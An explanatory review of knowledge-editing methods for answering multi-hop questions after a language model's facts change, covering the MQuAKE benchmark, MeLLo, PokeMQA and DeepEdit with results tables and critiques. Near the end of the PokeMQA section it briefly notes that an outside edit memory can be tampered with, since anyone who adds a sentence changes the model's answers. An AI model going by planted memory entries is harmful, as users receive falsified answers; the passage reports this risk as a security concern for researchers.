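# PokeMQA and DeepEdit: answering multi-hop questions after a language model's facts are edited

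## The problem in 2023: edited models that could not reason from their edits

A large language model learns most of its factual knowledge in training and stores it in its parameters, which are billions of numerical weights. Some of those facts go out of date, and some were wrong to begin with. Retraining a large model to correct a few facts is rarely affordable, so researchers have developed cheaper techniques, called knowledge editing, to change one fact and leave the rest alone. PokeMQA (December 2023) and DeepEdit (2024) are two such methods, designed for questions that depend on a changed fact without mentioning it. Both build on a benchmark called MQuAKE and on MeLLo, the baseline method that came with it.

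### Facts, edits and chains

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit, written (s, r, o → o′), replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation. After the edit (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak), the model must treat Sunak as prime minister, and it should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the British prime minister.

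That last question has two hops. A multi-hop question depends on a chain of facts (s₁, r₁, o₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ) in which each object is the subject of the next fact (oᵢ = sᵢ₊₁). The question names only s₁ and asks for oₙ, so the model has to work out everything in between.

One question in the benchmark asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Two edits apply to it:

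| Hop | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton | WALL-E, creator, **James Watt** (edit) |
| 2 | Andrew Stanton, employer, Pixar | James Watt, employer, University of Glasgow |
| 3 | Pixar, headquarters location, Emeryville | University of Glasgow, headquarters location, **Beijing** (edit) |

The first edit gives the second hop a new subject, so the answer to that hop changes even though it was not edited. The model must supply the new answer, Watt's employer, from its own knowledge. The second edit concerns a university that was not in the original chain, so it matters only if the model has applied the first edit.

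### Two ways to make an edit

Weight editing inserts the new fact by changing the model's parameters. Memory-based editing leaves the model unchanged, keeps the edits in an outside store (the edit memory, usually one sentence per edit) and consults that store for each question. *PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) favours memory-based editing because it is simple and works with any underlying model, including one whose weights only its owner can change. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) says that this approach needs extra computation at answering time and has trouble with large numbers of edits. It also says that weight editing makes the parameters drift as edits accumulate, until the model forgets earlier edits and some of what it learned in training.

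### How MQuAKE works

Zhong and colleagues built their chains from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. They chose 37 common relations, kept the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia, and sampled chains of two, three or four facts. They ran most of their tests on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which was small even in 2023. They discarded every chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall on its own, so when the unedited model answers a question wrongly, the reason cannot be that it doesn't know one of the individual facts. ChatGPT wrote three phrasings of the question for each remaining chain.

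MQuAKE-CF (for "counterfactual") uses invented edits. The researchers replaced one or more objects in a chain with others that fit the same relation, for example making James Watt the creator of WALL-E. They kept the result only if the final answer changed, which left 9,218 instances. For MQuAKE-T, which uses real changes, Zhong and colleagues compared Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and kept six relations, such as head of government, where a difference usually reflected a real-world change. The 1,868 instances in MQuAKE-T have one edit each, and only two of them have four hops. The invented edits are the cleaner test in one respect, because a newer model's training data may include the real changes.

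The MQuAKE team ran its main experiments on a subset of 3,000 MQuAKE-CF instances, known as MQuAKE-CF-3K. PokeMQA and DeepEdit were later tested on it too. In September 2024 the team revised the subset to remove conflicts between instances, and later work such as *HyperPatch* (2026) calls the revised set MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2. The MQuAKE figures below come from the September 2024 version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

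An experiment on MQuAKE also has an edit batch size, the number of instances whose edits apply at the same time. At batch size 1, a method handles only the one to four edits that belong to the question. With 100 instances, or all 3,000, it must find those few edits among many unrelated ones.

The main score, multi-hop accuracy, is generous because an instance counts as solved if the model answers any one of the question's three phrasings correctly. A model with an independent 20% chance on each phrasing would score 49%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because a model that answers one phrasing correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly. Only the final answer counts, so a model can also score through faulty reasoning, as MeLLo sometimes did.

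### What weight editing achieved in 2023

Zhong and colleagues put four weight-editing methods through this test. Fine-tuning simply continues training on the new facts. MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes. ROME locates the layer of the model where a fact seems to reside and rewrites it there, and MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once. The results on GPT-J, at batch size 1, were these (in %):

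| Method | Edits recalled | Instances with every single fact recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy with reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEMIT inserted 96.2% of the edits, but multi-hop accuracy fell from 40.5%, counting the old answers as correct, to 7.0%, counting the new ones. In 91.3% of instances (middle column), the edited model could state every fact in the new chain when asked for each separately, but it could almost never combine them to answer the multi-hop question. Before editing, GPT-J already failed on most questions despite knowing all the facts, and editing removed most of the ability it had. Vicuna-7B, a somewhat newer model, did no better. After editing with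 ROME, it recalled 99.7% of the edits but answered only 6.9% of the multi-hop questions.

Letting the model write out its reasoning helped ROME most, and chiefly on short chains: 37.3% on two-hop questions against 10.0% on three-hop ones.

### Weight editing since then

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the problem to the layers from which a model retrieves facts. In its example, a model is edited so that it gives Hartford as the capital of Spain. Asked for the capital of the country where Picasso held citizenship, the model still answers Madrid. The paper found that GPT-J retrieves a fact from its early layers when the question names the subject, and from deeper layers when the model has to infer the subject first. ROME and MEMIT change only the early layers, so the model still retrieves the old fact at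 later hops. The obvious remedy is to write each edit into more layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six layers, which raised ROME's accuracy on two-hop questions from 16.1% to 31.6% but reduced the share of neighbouring facts that stayed intact from 76% to 17%.

Training on exercises worked better. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model on small problems that require the new fact, such as finding the page of an imaginary book that mentions a person's new country. This brought multi-hop accuracy on Llama-3-8B to 57.3%, compared with 11.5% for MEMIT. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) changes weights only in the parts of the network involved in the chain of reasoning, and reached 59.3% on GPT-J.

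These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because when the edited fact is the last hop, the right answer is the word the model was trained to say. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated out 213 two-hop questions in which an unedited hop follows the edited one. On those, CaKE scored about 30%, the same as plain fine-tuning. Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the model so that its internal state at a phrase like "the country of citizenship of this person" matches its state when it reads the new country's name. With LEGIBLE, three models of seven to eight billion parameters answered 62% to 71% of these questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the unedited models on the same chains with their original facts.

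Weight editing can now produce facts that a model reasons with, which it could not do in 2023. However, the MQuAKE tests of LEGIBLE edited the model for one case at a time, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their method would still work after thousands of edits. Simple retrieval also remains hard to beat. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that simple retrieval scored 0.44 with Qwen2.5-7B on RippleEdits, another benchmark for the consequences of edits, while ROME, AlphaEdit and WISE, which alter or add weights, scored 0.17 or less. The comparison did not include CaKE or LEGIBLE.

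### MeLLo, the first memory-based answer

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues drew the conclusion that the edits had better stay outside the model. Their method, MeLLo, turns each edit into a sentence and stores it in an edit memory. An off-the-shelf retrieval model, Contriever, converts every sentence into a vector, so that a search can find the stored edit closest in meaning to a given question. The language model receives a prompt with four worked examples and then proceeds as follows:

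1. It writes the first subquestion, a question about a single fact.
2. It writes a tentative answer from its own, unedited knowledge.
3. Generation pauses while Contriever finds the edit nearest to the subquestion, and MeLLo adds that sentence to the prompt.
4. The model judges whether the retrieved edit contradicts the tentative answer. If it does, the model takes its answer from the edit; otherwise the tentative answer stands.
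5. The model uses that answer to write the next subquestion, or gives the final answer if the chain is complete.

The paper illustrates this with a question about the capital of the country of which Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. The model first names Jared Kushner as the spouse. Contriever returns an irrelevant sentence about David Cameron's marriage, so the model keeps Kushner as its answer. Next the model generates the statement that Kushner is a citizen of the United States, but the memory holds an edit that makes him a citizen of Canada, so the model switches to Canada. It then proposes Ottawa as Canada's capital. This time the nearest edit makes Seattle the capital of the United States. The model has to disregard this edit because it does not concern Canada, and it answers Ottawa.

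MeLLo needs no training and no access to the weights, so it runs on commercial models. On GPT-3.5 it answered 52.1% of MQuAKE-CF instances correctly at batch size 1 and 30.9% with all 3,000 instances' edits in memory. The paper's main results table lists 68.7% and 41.2% for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the same family, but that table probably predates the revision, since its MEMIT score for single instances also differs from the one elsewhere in the paper. MeLLo's accuracy depends heavily on the underlying model. In the same table, it reached only 20.3% with GPT-J at batch size 1, still ahead of MEMIT's 12.3%.

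### Why a single prompt was too much

Accuracy falls with batch size partly because retrieval gets worse. Contriever found all the edits an instance needed in 88.1% of cases at batch size 1, but in only 59.7% with the full memory. Retrieval failures do not explain all the errors, however. At batch size 1, the model answered only 52.1% of instances correctly, so at least 36% of its answers were wrong even though Contriever had retrieved all the necessary edits.

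Gu and colleagues attribute the problem to the prompt, which makes one model break up the question, answer the pieces and check for conflicts, all in one running text. They expect the prompt's four examples to teach conflict checking poorly, because the examples are embedded in a longer task and the checking requires a close comparison of two statements. For instance, the model must detect that a sentence about "the British Prime Minister" and one about "the Prime Minister of the UK" cannot both be true if they name different people. The researchers also expect the editing instructions to distract the model from the question's grammar, so that it picks out the wrong subquestions.

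MeLLo's search always returns an edit, which makes the check even harder. Most subquestions in a long chain may have no relevant edit, and the model must then reject a sentence that Contriever retrieved because it resembles the subquestion.

The limited direct evidence suggests that the contradiction check is the weak step. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a case in which MeLLo retrieved the relevant edit but failed to notice that it contradicted the tentative answer. *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (2024) gives counts, but for a version of MeLLo adapted to work across languages. With edits in English, 63.3% of the examined samples were correct, the model made a mistake at the contradiction step in 29.3%, and it retrieved the wrong edit in 3.6%.

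## PokeMQA, December 2023: a separate detector decides when an edit applies

Gu and colleagues released PokeMQA in December 2023 and presented it in August 2024 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. They think that breaking up the question and checking for conflicts interfere with each other when one prompt handles both, as in MeLLo. In PokeMQA, the language model still breaks up the question and answers the pieces, but a small trained classifier, the scope detector, decides whether an edit applies.

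### One question, step by step

PokeMQA's prompt contains four worked examples. One uses the question Zhong and colleagues used to illustrate MeLLo, about the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. The edit memory again lists her husband, Jared Kushner, as a citizen of Canada.

1. Before the language model starts, a program finds the named entity in the question, Ivanka Trump, and looks it up in Wikidata. PokeMQA then adds a line to the question: "Entity of Question: Ivanka Trump, a human." Gu and colleagues call this line the knowledge prompt.
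2. The model writes the first subquestion, which asks who Ivanka Trump's spouse is.
3. The scope detector finds no edit that answers this subquestion, so the model answers from its own knowledge. It then repeats the bare name, Jared Kushner, on a separate line.
4. The model asks for Kushner's country of citizenship. This time the detector finds an edit, and PokeMQA inserts the sentence "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada" where the model's own answer would have stood. The model extracts "Canada".
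5. The model asks for the capital of Canada. No edit applies, so it answers Ottawa and gives that as the final answer.

MeLLo had the model judge a retrieved sentence after every subquestion, whereas PokeMQA gives the model a sentence from the memory only if the detector has accepted it. This also reduces the number of input tokens and the running time. In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured 589 input tokens for PokeMQA and 756 for MeLLo, and average times of 5.4 and 7.2 seconds per case.

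The knowledge prompt is meant to help with the first subquestion. Later subquestions start from an entity that the model has just named, but for the first one the model must find the starting entity in a long, nested question. PokeMQA uses ELQ for this, an entity linker from *Efficient One-Pass End-to-End Entity Linking for Questions* (2020) that finds the entities in a question and matches them to database entries in a single pass. PokeMQA then adds one Wikidata fact about the entity, chosen at random from its "instance of" and "subclass of" facts. MQuAKE has no edits to either relation, so the added fact cannot contradict an edit.

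### How the scope detector works

The idea of a scope detector comes from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. They defined the scope of an edit as the inputs whose correct answer the edit changes, and trained a classifier to recognise them. Their system, SERAC, passes any input within the scope to a second small model, which writes the new answer.

In PokeMQA, Gu and colleagues narrowed the scope of an edit (s, r, o → o′) to single-fact questions that ask for relation r of subject s, in any wording. "What is the country of origin of hockey?" and "Where did hockey originate?" are both within the scope of an edit to hockey's origin, but a multi-hop question that depends on that origin is not. The detector therefore needs to recognise paraphrases, and the language model can do the reasoning.

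The detector consists of two classifiers, both fine-tuned from DistilBERT, a compact language model. Each takes an edit sentence t and a subquestion q and outputs a score g(t, q) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the edit covers the subquestion.

The pre-detector converts t and q into vectors separately and scores them by distance:

g(t, q) = exp(−‖E(t) − E(q)‖²)

Here E is the vector that DistilBERT produces. Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls to 0.5 when the squared distance reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Scoring is fast because the system can compute the vectors of all the edits in advance.

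The conflict disambiguator reads the edit and the subquestion as one text, so it can compare them word by word, but it needs a separate run for every pair. Mitchell and colleagues had tried both designs as alternatives. On a hard question-answering test with ten edits, a DistilBERT classifier that read both texts together raised SERAC's success rate from 92.1% to 98.3%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that single vectors are especially poor at capturing small differences, such as 105,000 versus 111,000 deaths.

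PokeMQA uses one after the other:

1. The pre-detector scores every edit in the memory and keeps those with a score of at least 0.5.
2. If it keeps none, the language model answers from its own knowledge.
3. If it keeps exactly one, PokeMQA uses that edit.
4. If it keeps several, the disambiguator scores each of them, and PokeMQA uses the one with the highest score, provided that this is at least 0.5. Otherwise it uses no edit.

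With all 2,786 edits of MQuAKE-CF-3K in memory, the disambiguator made only 2.75 predictions on average, so it adds almost nothing to the cost.

Gu and colleagues call the detector's output a "factual conflict signal", but the detector never compares two answers. It doesn't need to, because if an edit covers the subquestion, the edited answer is correct whatever the model would have answered before. However, a false match does more damage than in MeLLo, where the language model could still reject an irrelevant sentence, because PokeMQA puts the sentence straight into the answer line. The third step is the weak point because a lone candidate never reaches the more accurate classifier. For example, if the pre-detector wrongly matches an edit about the capital of the United States to a question about Canada's capital, the classifier can catch the error only if another edit also passes the threshold.

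### Training the detector

For training data, Gu and colleagues took edits from the full MQuAKE-CF set and removed any that shared a subject and relation with a fact in the test sets. Vicuna-13B, an open language model, wrote three differently worded questions for each remaining edit. Both classifiers learned from the resulting pairs by minimising this loss:

L = −log g(tᵢ, qᵢ) − E[log(1 − g(tᵢ, qₙ))]

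The first term penalises a low score for an edit paired with its own question. The second penalises a high score for the same edit paired with qₙ, a question that belongs to a different edit and is drawn at random from the same training batch. Training used 20 such mismatched questions per true pair for the pre-detector and one for the disambiguator.

The researchers found that choosing the final classifiers by ordinary accuracy often left them undertrained. They put this down to the special nature of the task without going into detail, but simple arithmetic shows why accuracy is a poor guide. A classifier that judges 99.9% of pairs correctly sounds excellent, yet with 2,786 edits in memory it would accept nearly three wrong ones for every subquestion. Gu and colleagues replaced accuracy with two stricter measures, both calculated on held-out pairs:

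- **Success Rate** is the share of questions for which the correct edit scores at least as high as every other edit.
- **Block Rate** is the share of questions for which every incorrect edit scores below 0.5.

They stopped training when the sum of the two measures was highest. Neither measure requires the correct edit to reach 0.5, so a classifier could in principle score perfectly on both and still miss edits, though the first term of the loss makes this less likely.

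### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Gu and colleagues noticed that MeLLo often reached correct final answers without following the chain. In one example with GPT-3.5, the question asks for the current head of state of the country that the band Buckcherry comes from. The model correctly generated a subquestion about Buckcherry's country of origin and answered "United States". MeLLo's search then returned an edit naming Joe Biden as the US head of state. The model generated text saying that this did not contradict its answer, but then gave Joe Biden as the answer to both the subquestion and the original question. The final answer counted as correct under MQuAKE's scoring, even though the model had given a person as the band's country of origin.

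PokeMQA's stricter measure, hop-wise answering accuracy (Hop-Acc), catches such cases by requiring the model's full sequence of answers to match the correct sequence ⟨s₁, o₁, …, oₙ⟩ exactly. For Buckcherry the correct sequence is Buckcherry, United States, Joe Biden, and the model skipped the middle entry. As in MQuAKE, the model needs to succeed on only one of three phrasings of each question. Hop-Acc applies only to methods that write out each intermediate answer, and it would also reject valid reasoning that included an extra step.

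On MQuAKE-T, the set of real changes, with LLaMA-2-7B and one edited instance at a time, MeLLo scored 97.7% on accuracy but 0.21% on Hop-Acc, or about four of 1,868 instances. PokeMQA scored 75.43% and 60.44%. Each MQuAKE-T instance has a single edit, so at batch size 1 MeLLo's memory contains one sentence and its search always returns it. When the edited fact is the last hop, as in the Buckcherry question, a model that copies the name from that sentence will always be right, even if it ignores the question. MeLLo's accuracy was lower with the more capable GPT-3.5, at 88.12%, which Gu and colleagues take as further evidence of shortcuts. Its Hop-Acc with that model was 52.84%, compared with 68.09% for PokeMQA.

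### Results on invented edits

The main comparison used MQuAKE-CF-3K as it stood before the 2024 revision, with 1,000 questions each of two, three and four hops. MeLLo's scores therefore differ somewhat from those Zhong and colleagues now report. All figures are in %:

| Model | Method | Accuracy, 1 edited | Hop-Acc, 1 edited | Accuracy, all edited | Hop-Acc, all edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
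| LLaMA-2-7B | MeLLo | 33.57 | 9.90 | 17.33 | 9.90 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | PokeMQA | 44.13 | 30.60 | 32.83 | 23.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 57.43 | 28.80 | 35.27 | 25.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | PokeMQA | 67.27 | 56.37 | 45.87 | 39.77 |

PokeMQA scored highest throughout, and at batch size 1 its lead was larger on Hop-Acc than on accuracy. With GPT-3.5 and one edited instance, 84% of PokeMQA's correct answers came from a correct chain, compared with about half of MeLLo's. The weight-editing methods were far behind at larger batch sizes. On LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning's accuracy fell from 28.2% for single instances to 2.37% for batches of 100, where MEMIT's accuracy was 9.4%.

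Accuracy and Hop-Acc also fall by different amounts as the memory fills up. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo's accuracy fell by 22 points when the memory grew from one edited instance to all of them, but its Hop-Acc fell by only 3.5. Most of the correct answers it lost had come from faulty chains. This is probably because a small memory contains only the question's own edits, so a sentence picked for the wrong reason may still contain the final answer. PokeMQA's Hop-Acc, which started higher, fell by nearly 17 points, and its lead over MeLLo shrank from 28 points to 14.

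### Where the improvement came from

Gu and colleagues removed parts of PokeMQA to see how much each contributed. They also gave MeLLo the pre-detector in place of its usual search model, Contriever. These are the Hop-Acc scores with GPT-3.5 on MQuAKE-CF-3K (in %):

| Variant | 1 edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 28.80 | 25.30 |
| MeLLo, searching with the pre-detector | 29.53 | 21.20 |
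| PokeMQA with the pre-detector only | 49.00 | 29.93 |
| … plus the disambiguator | 49.00 | 34.27 |
| … plus the knowledge prompt | 56.07 | 33.83 |
| Full PokeMQA | 56.37 | 39.77 |

At batch size 1, most of the improvement comes from having a separate detector, instead of the language model, decide when an edit applies. The stripped-down PokeMQA scored 49.00%, while MeLLo with the same pre-detector scored 29.53%. The pre-detector did no more for MeLLo than Contriever had done, so better search can't explain the gap. Gu and colleagues conclude that separating the tasks is the key factor.

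This result supports only part of the paper's diagnosis. The paper argues that language models learn conflict checking poorly from a few examples, and that the checking distracts them from breaking up the question. The experiment changes both how edits are judged and whether the language model has to judge them. The stripped-down PokeMQA uses a trained classifier with a threshold, so it can return nothing when no edit scores high enough, while the modified MeLLo always receives the highest-scoring edit and must judge it. The gain might come entirely from better judgements about edits. Testing for distraction would require knowing how often MeLLo writes the right subquestions, but the paper reports this only for PokeMQA.

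The disambiguator makes no difference at batch size 1, where there are few edits to confuse, but adds four to six points when all edits are in memory. It helps more on MQuAKE-T, raising Hop-Acc from 56.32% to 67.88% with all edits in memory. There are only 96 edits, but they cover just six relations, so many of them look alike.

At batch size 1, the knowledge prompt raised the share of first subquestions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly from 74.0% to 83.8% on two-hop questions, and from 46.6% to 55.1% on four-hop ones. Even with the prompt, the first step remained the hardest. Averaged over all question lengths, the model answered the first subquestion correctly in 67.8% of instances and completed the whole chain correctly in 56.4%. If both figures use the same scoring rule, about three quarters of the failures occurred at the first subquestion.

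The knowledge prompt's benefit varies a lot by model and dataset. At batch size 1, it added over seven points of Hop-Acc with GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B but only about one with LLaMA-2-7B, and it made almost no difference for GPT-3.5 on MQuAKE-T. Gu and colleagues suggest that recent models already contain knowledge about the entities in MQuAKE-T, and recommend using the prompt selectively because of the extra resources it needs. Their explanation is doubtful, since the entities in MQuAKE-CF are also among the most heavily linked in Wikipedia.

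### Limits of the method

PokeMQA works only if the model's subquestions match the stored edits, and Liu and colleagues found that they sometimes don't. In one of their cases, an edit changes the continent of Los Angeles to Asia. The model generated a subquestion about which state Los Angeles is in, so the edit wasn't applied and the final answer was wrong. They call this edit skipping. The detector was right to leave the edit out, because a question about a state is outside the scope of an edit about a continent. A subquestion can also be too broad, combining the edited fact with another step. If an edit changes the US president and the model generates a subquestion asking directly who the First Lady is, PokeMQA may never apply the edit. Narrowing the scope to single facts made the detector easier to train, but it left PokeMQA dependent on how the language model divides the question.

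Accuracy also declines as questions require more hops. Some decline is unavoidable in any method that works hop by hop. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a two-hop chain succeeds 81% of the time and a four-hop chain 66%. *CHECK*, a later method from *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), shows the same decline. Gu and colleagues suspect that the growing length of the prompt also contributes, and they suggest shortening the prompt in future work.

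The detector's test was easier than practical use would be. The test edits were not in its training data, but it was trained on edits from the same benchmark, with the same relations and sentences built from the same kind of template. It might make more errors on edits that people wrote in their own words, or on edits with relations that were not in its training data.

Gu and colleagues also report a single run for each result, because of limited computing resources. With 3,000 instances, each score has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way. PokeMQA's leads over MeLLo are much larger than that, but the 0.3-point gain from adding the disambiguator to the knowledge prompt at batch size 1 is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers did not test how much the results would change if they retrained the detector from a different random start.

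Finally, Gu and colleagues warn that edit memories are "extremely vulnerable" to tampering. Anyone who can add a sentence to the memory can change the model's answers without changing its weights, and PokeMQA has no later step in which the language model could reject the added sentence. They say real applications would need reliable security around the memory, but PokeMQA does not provide any.

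## DeepEdit, 2024: choosing each reasoning step under constraints

PokeMQA moved the judgement about edits from the language model to a trained classifier. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses MeLLo's overloaded prompt in a different way, which requires no training. The language model still makes every judgement, but each one gets its own short prompt. The model writes one reasoning step at a time, and DeepEdit either keeps that step or replaces it with an edit.

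### Constraints on whole sentences

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a procedure called decoding picks one. Constrained decoding steers this choice, usually to control the words, sentiment or style of the text. FUDGE, for example, uses a separate classifier to adjust the probabilities. Such methods generally need access to the probabilities, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide. DeepEdit applies its constraints to whole reasoning steps instead, so it needs only the text the model writes.

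The paper's main example is the question "The writer of the novel '1984' died in which continent?" One edit moves George Orwell's death to Bucharest, and another moves Bucharest to North America. Suppose that the model has so far established only that Orwell wrote the novel. Each of the four constraints would then rule out a different kind of next step:

| Constraint | Requirement | A next step that breaks it |
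|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | The step does not repeat an earlier one | The writer of "1984" is George Orwell. |
| Coherence | The step connects with the one before it | Bucharest is located in North America. |
| Receptiveness | The step does not contradict an edit | George Orwell died in London. |
| Pertinence | The step is relevant to the question | George Orwell wrote "Animal Farm". |

The sentence about Bucharest is true under the edits and the chain will need it, but it comes one step too early. (The paper's definition of conciseness is that "every step is identical", an evident slip, since the stated purpose is to remove loops.)

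### From a draft step to an accepted one

DeepEdit's prompt contains worked examples in which a chain of plain statements leads to an answer. Unlike MeLLo's examples, they contain no subquestions, retrieved sentences or remarks about contradictions. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The model drafts the next step. If the draft already gives the final answer, DeepEdit returns it and stops.
2. Otherwise DeepEdit uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to turn the draft into a vector, and retrieves the N edits with the nearest vectors. By default N is 2. The draft and the retrieved edits make N + 1 candidates.
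3. Four verifiers, one per constraint, test the candidates. Each verifier is the same language model that wrote the draft, with a prompt showing a few pairs of sentences that satisfy the constraint and a few that break it.
4. DeepEdit prefers a valid edit to the model's own draft, and among valid edits it prefers the one nearest to the draft. It adds the chosen sentence to the chain and begins the next iteration.

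In the paper's pseudocode, DeepEdit checks the edits in order of distance and takes the first that passes, which gives the same choice with fewer checks.

On the Orwell question, the model first names Orwell as the writer, and DeepEdit should keep that step. The model might next draft the true statement that Orwell died in London. The Bucharest edit replaces this draft because it is close in meaning, connects with the previous step and bears on the question. The model might then place Bucharest in Europe, and the second edit replaces that too. Finally, the model gives North America as the answer. Wang and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 reached this answer with DeepEdit, but with MeLLo it failed to write the subquestion it needed.

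DeepEdit uses a looser test for edits than the earlier methods. MeLLo checks whether an edit contradicts the tentative answer, and PokeMQA's trained detector checks whether it matches the subquestion. DeepEdit's verifiers check only whether the edit would make an acceptable next step, even if the draft was about something else. This can rescue a chain when the model drafts an unhelpful step and the right edit is nearby, but it can also derail a good chain. If the memory contained an edit making Orwell a citizen of Japan, that sentence would connect with the previous step and might look relevant to a question about continents. If the verifiers accepted it, DeepEdit would choose it over a correct draft.

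The pseudocode does not check the final answer. If the model skips steps and drafts "Europe is the answer" in the second iteration, the pseudocode returns Europe before searching for any edit.

### The cost of searching, and the missing way back

Several candidates may be valid at the same step. A breadth-first search would continue from all of them, so c valid candidates per step over h hops would produce cʰ chains. For example, three candidates at each of four hops would give 81 chains. DeepEdit follows only its preferred candidate, so its work grows in proportion to the number of hops, written O(h).

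Wang and colleagues compared DeepEdit with breadth-first search on the three- and four-hop questions of MQuAKE-CF-3K, which they call MQuAKE-3K. With LLaMA-2-7B, breadth-first search took 11.5 steps per question and DeepEdit took 3.9. Three valid candidates per step would have produced far more than 11.5 steps, so the verifiers must usually have rejected most candidates. DeepEdit also generated its text in about a third of the time that either breadth-first search or MeLLo took. MeLLo took only 4.5 steps per question, but its text also includes subquestions and retrieved edits.

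The paper describes DeepEdit's overhead as "negligible", which is hard to accept without knowing whether the measured time includes the verifiers. Checking three candidates against four constraints can require up to twelve extra calls to the language model at each step. Those calls are short, though, and their total grows only in proportion to the number of hops.

The paper's appendix also lists backtracking as an advantage over MeLLo. In a depth-first search, backtracking means returning to an earlier choice when a path fails and trying another candidate. But when the pseudocode accepts an edit, it adds that edit to the prompt, ignores the remaining edits and moves on without backtracking, so the search is greedy in the same sense as MeLLo's.

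The project page for *DeepEdit* describes a version that could backtrack. A "local" verifier puts every acceptable candidate on a stack, a "global" verifier checks whether the chain has produced an answer, and if it hasn't, DeepEdit takes another candidate from the stack. Even this version would recover only from chains that ended without an answer, because a chain that reached a wrong answer would pass the global check. Backtracking also weakens the efficiency claim, because a search that keeps returning to earlier choices can explore as many chains as breadth-first search. The paper limits the O(h) figure to "the base case".

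### Changes between January and November 2024

Wang, Chen, Nanyun Peng and Kai-Wei Chang first posted the paper in January 2024 and last revised it in November. The summary in the *DeepEdit* code repository probably dates from the earliest version, since it lists only three aims, "coherence, relevance, and awareness", and doesn't mention the two test sets that the paper later introduced. The project page includes all four constraints and both test sets, but it refers to section numbers that are no longer in the November paper, so the stack and two-level verification it describes probably belong to an intermediate version. The November version uses a simple ranking of the candidates instead.

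The main accuracy figures on the project page match those in the November paper. Either the researchers rewrote the description without changing the program, or the results come from the older search. Neither the project page nor the repository lists a journal or conference, and the paper seems to have remained a preprint.

### Two new test sets

While testing DeepEdit, Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the instances in MQuAKE-CF-3K had wrong answers once all the edits were in force together. In one instance, an edit makes the film director Frank R. Strayer a Canadian, and the question asks who heads the government of Strayer's country. The recorded answer is Justin Trudeau. But an edit from another instance, about Paul Mooney, makes Abd El Azim Wazir the head of Canada's government. With both edits in memory, a method that correctly applies them answers Wazir and is marked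 wrong.

The researchers counted 998 instances with such cross-instance conflicts. A method that obeyed every edit could therefore score no more than about 67% with the full memory. They removed these instances and called the remaining set MQuAKE-2002, after its size. This set is also somewhat easier because its questions average 2.7 hops instead of 3.0.

The second set, MQuAKE-hard, tests whether a method can combine many edits. MQuAKE-CF-3K rarely tests this because more than 60% of its instances have at most two edits. MQuAKE-hard consists of 429 other instances from MQuAKE, each with four hops and four edits, and none of them conflict.

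### Results against MeLLo

The paper compares DeepEdit with MeLLo on three models, with the edits of 100 instances or of all instances in memory. These are the multi-hop accuracies in %:

| Model | Instances edited | CF-3K, MeLLo | CF-3K, DeepEdit | Hard, MeLLo | Hard, DeepEdit | 2002, MeLLo | 2002, DeepEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 100 | 16.3 | 27.6 | 1.9 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 29.5 |
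| LLaMA-2-7B | all | 10.8 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 29.9 | 47.2 | 3.7 | 51.3 | 31.2 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | all | 20.0 | 38.0 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 25.1 | 53.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 100 | 32.2 | 49.1 | 4.7 | 52.0 | 33.5 | 60.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | all | 25.6 | 38.8 | 2.3 | 49.2 | 27.8 | 54.8 |

These scores are not comparable with those in the PokeMQA paper, partly because DeepEdit tested only the first of each question's three phrasings, whereas PokeMQA gave credit if any of the three succeeded. The comparison also omits PokeMQA, although it had appeared a month before DeepEdit. The other four baselines all scored below MeLLo. Two of them, MEND and MEMIT, edit the model's weights, and the other two, IKE and ICE, put edits directly into the prompt.

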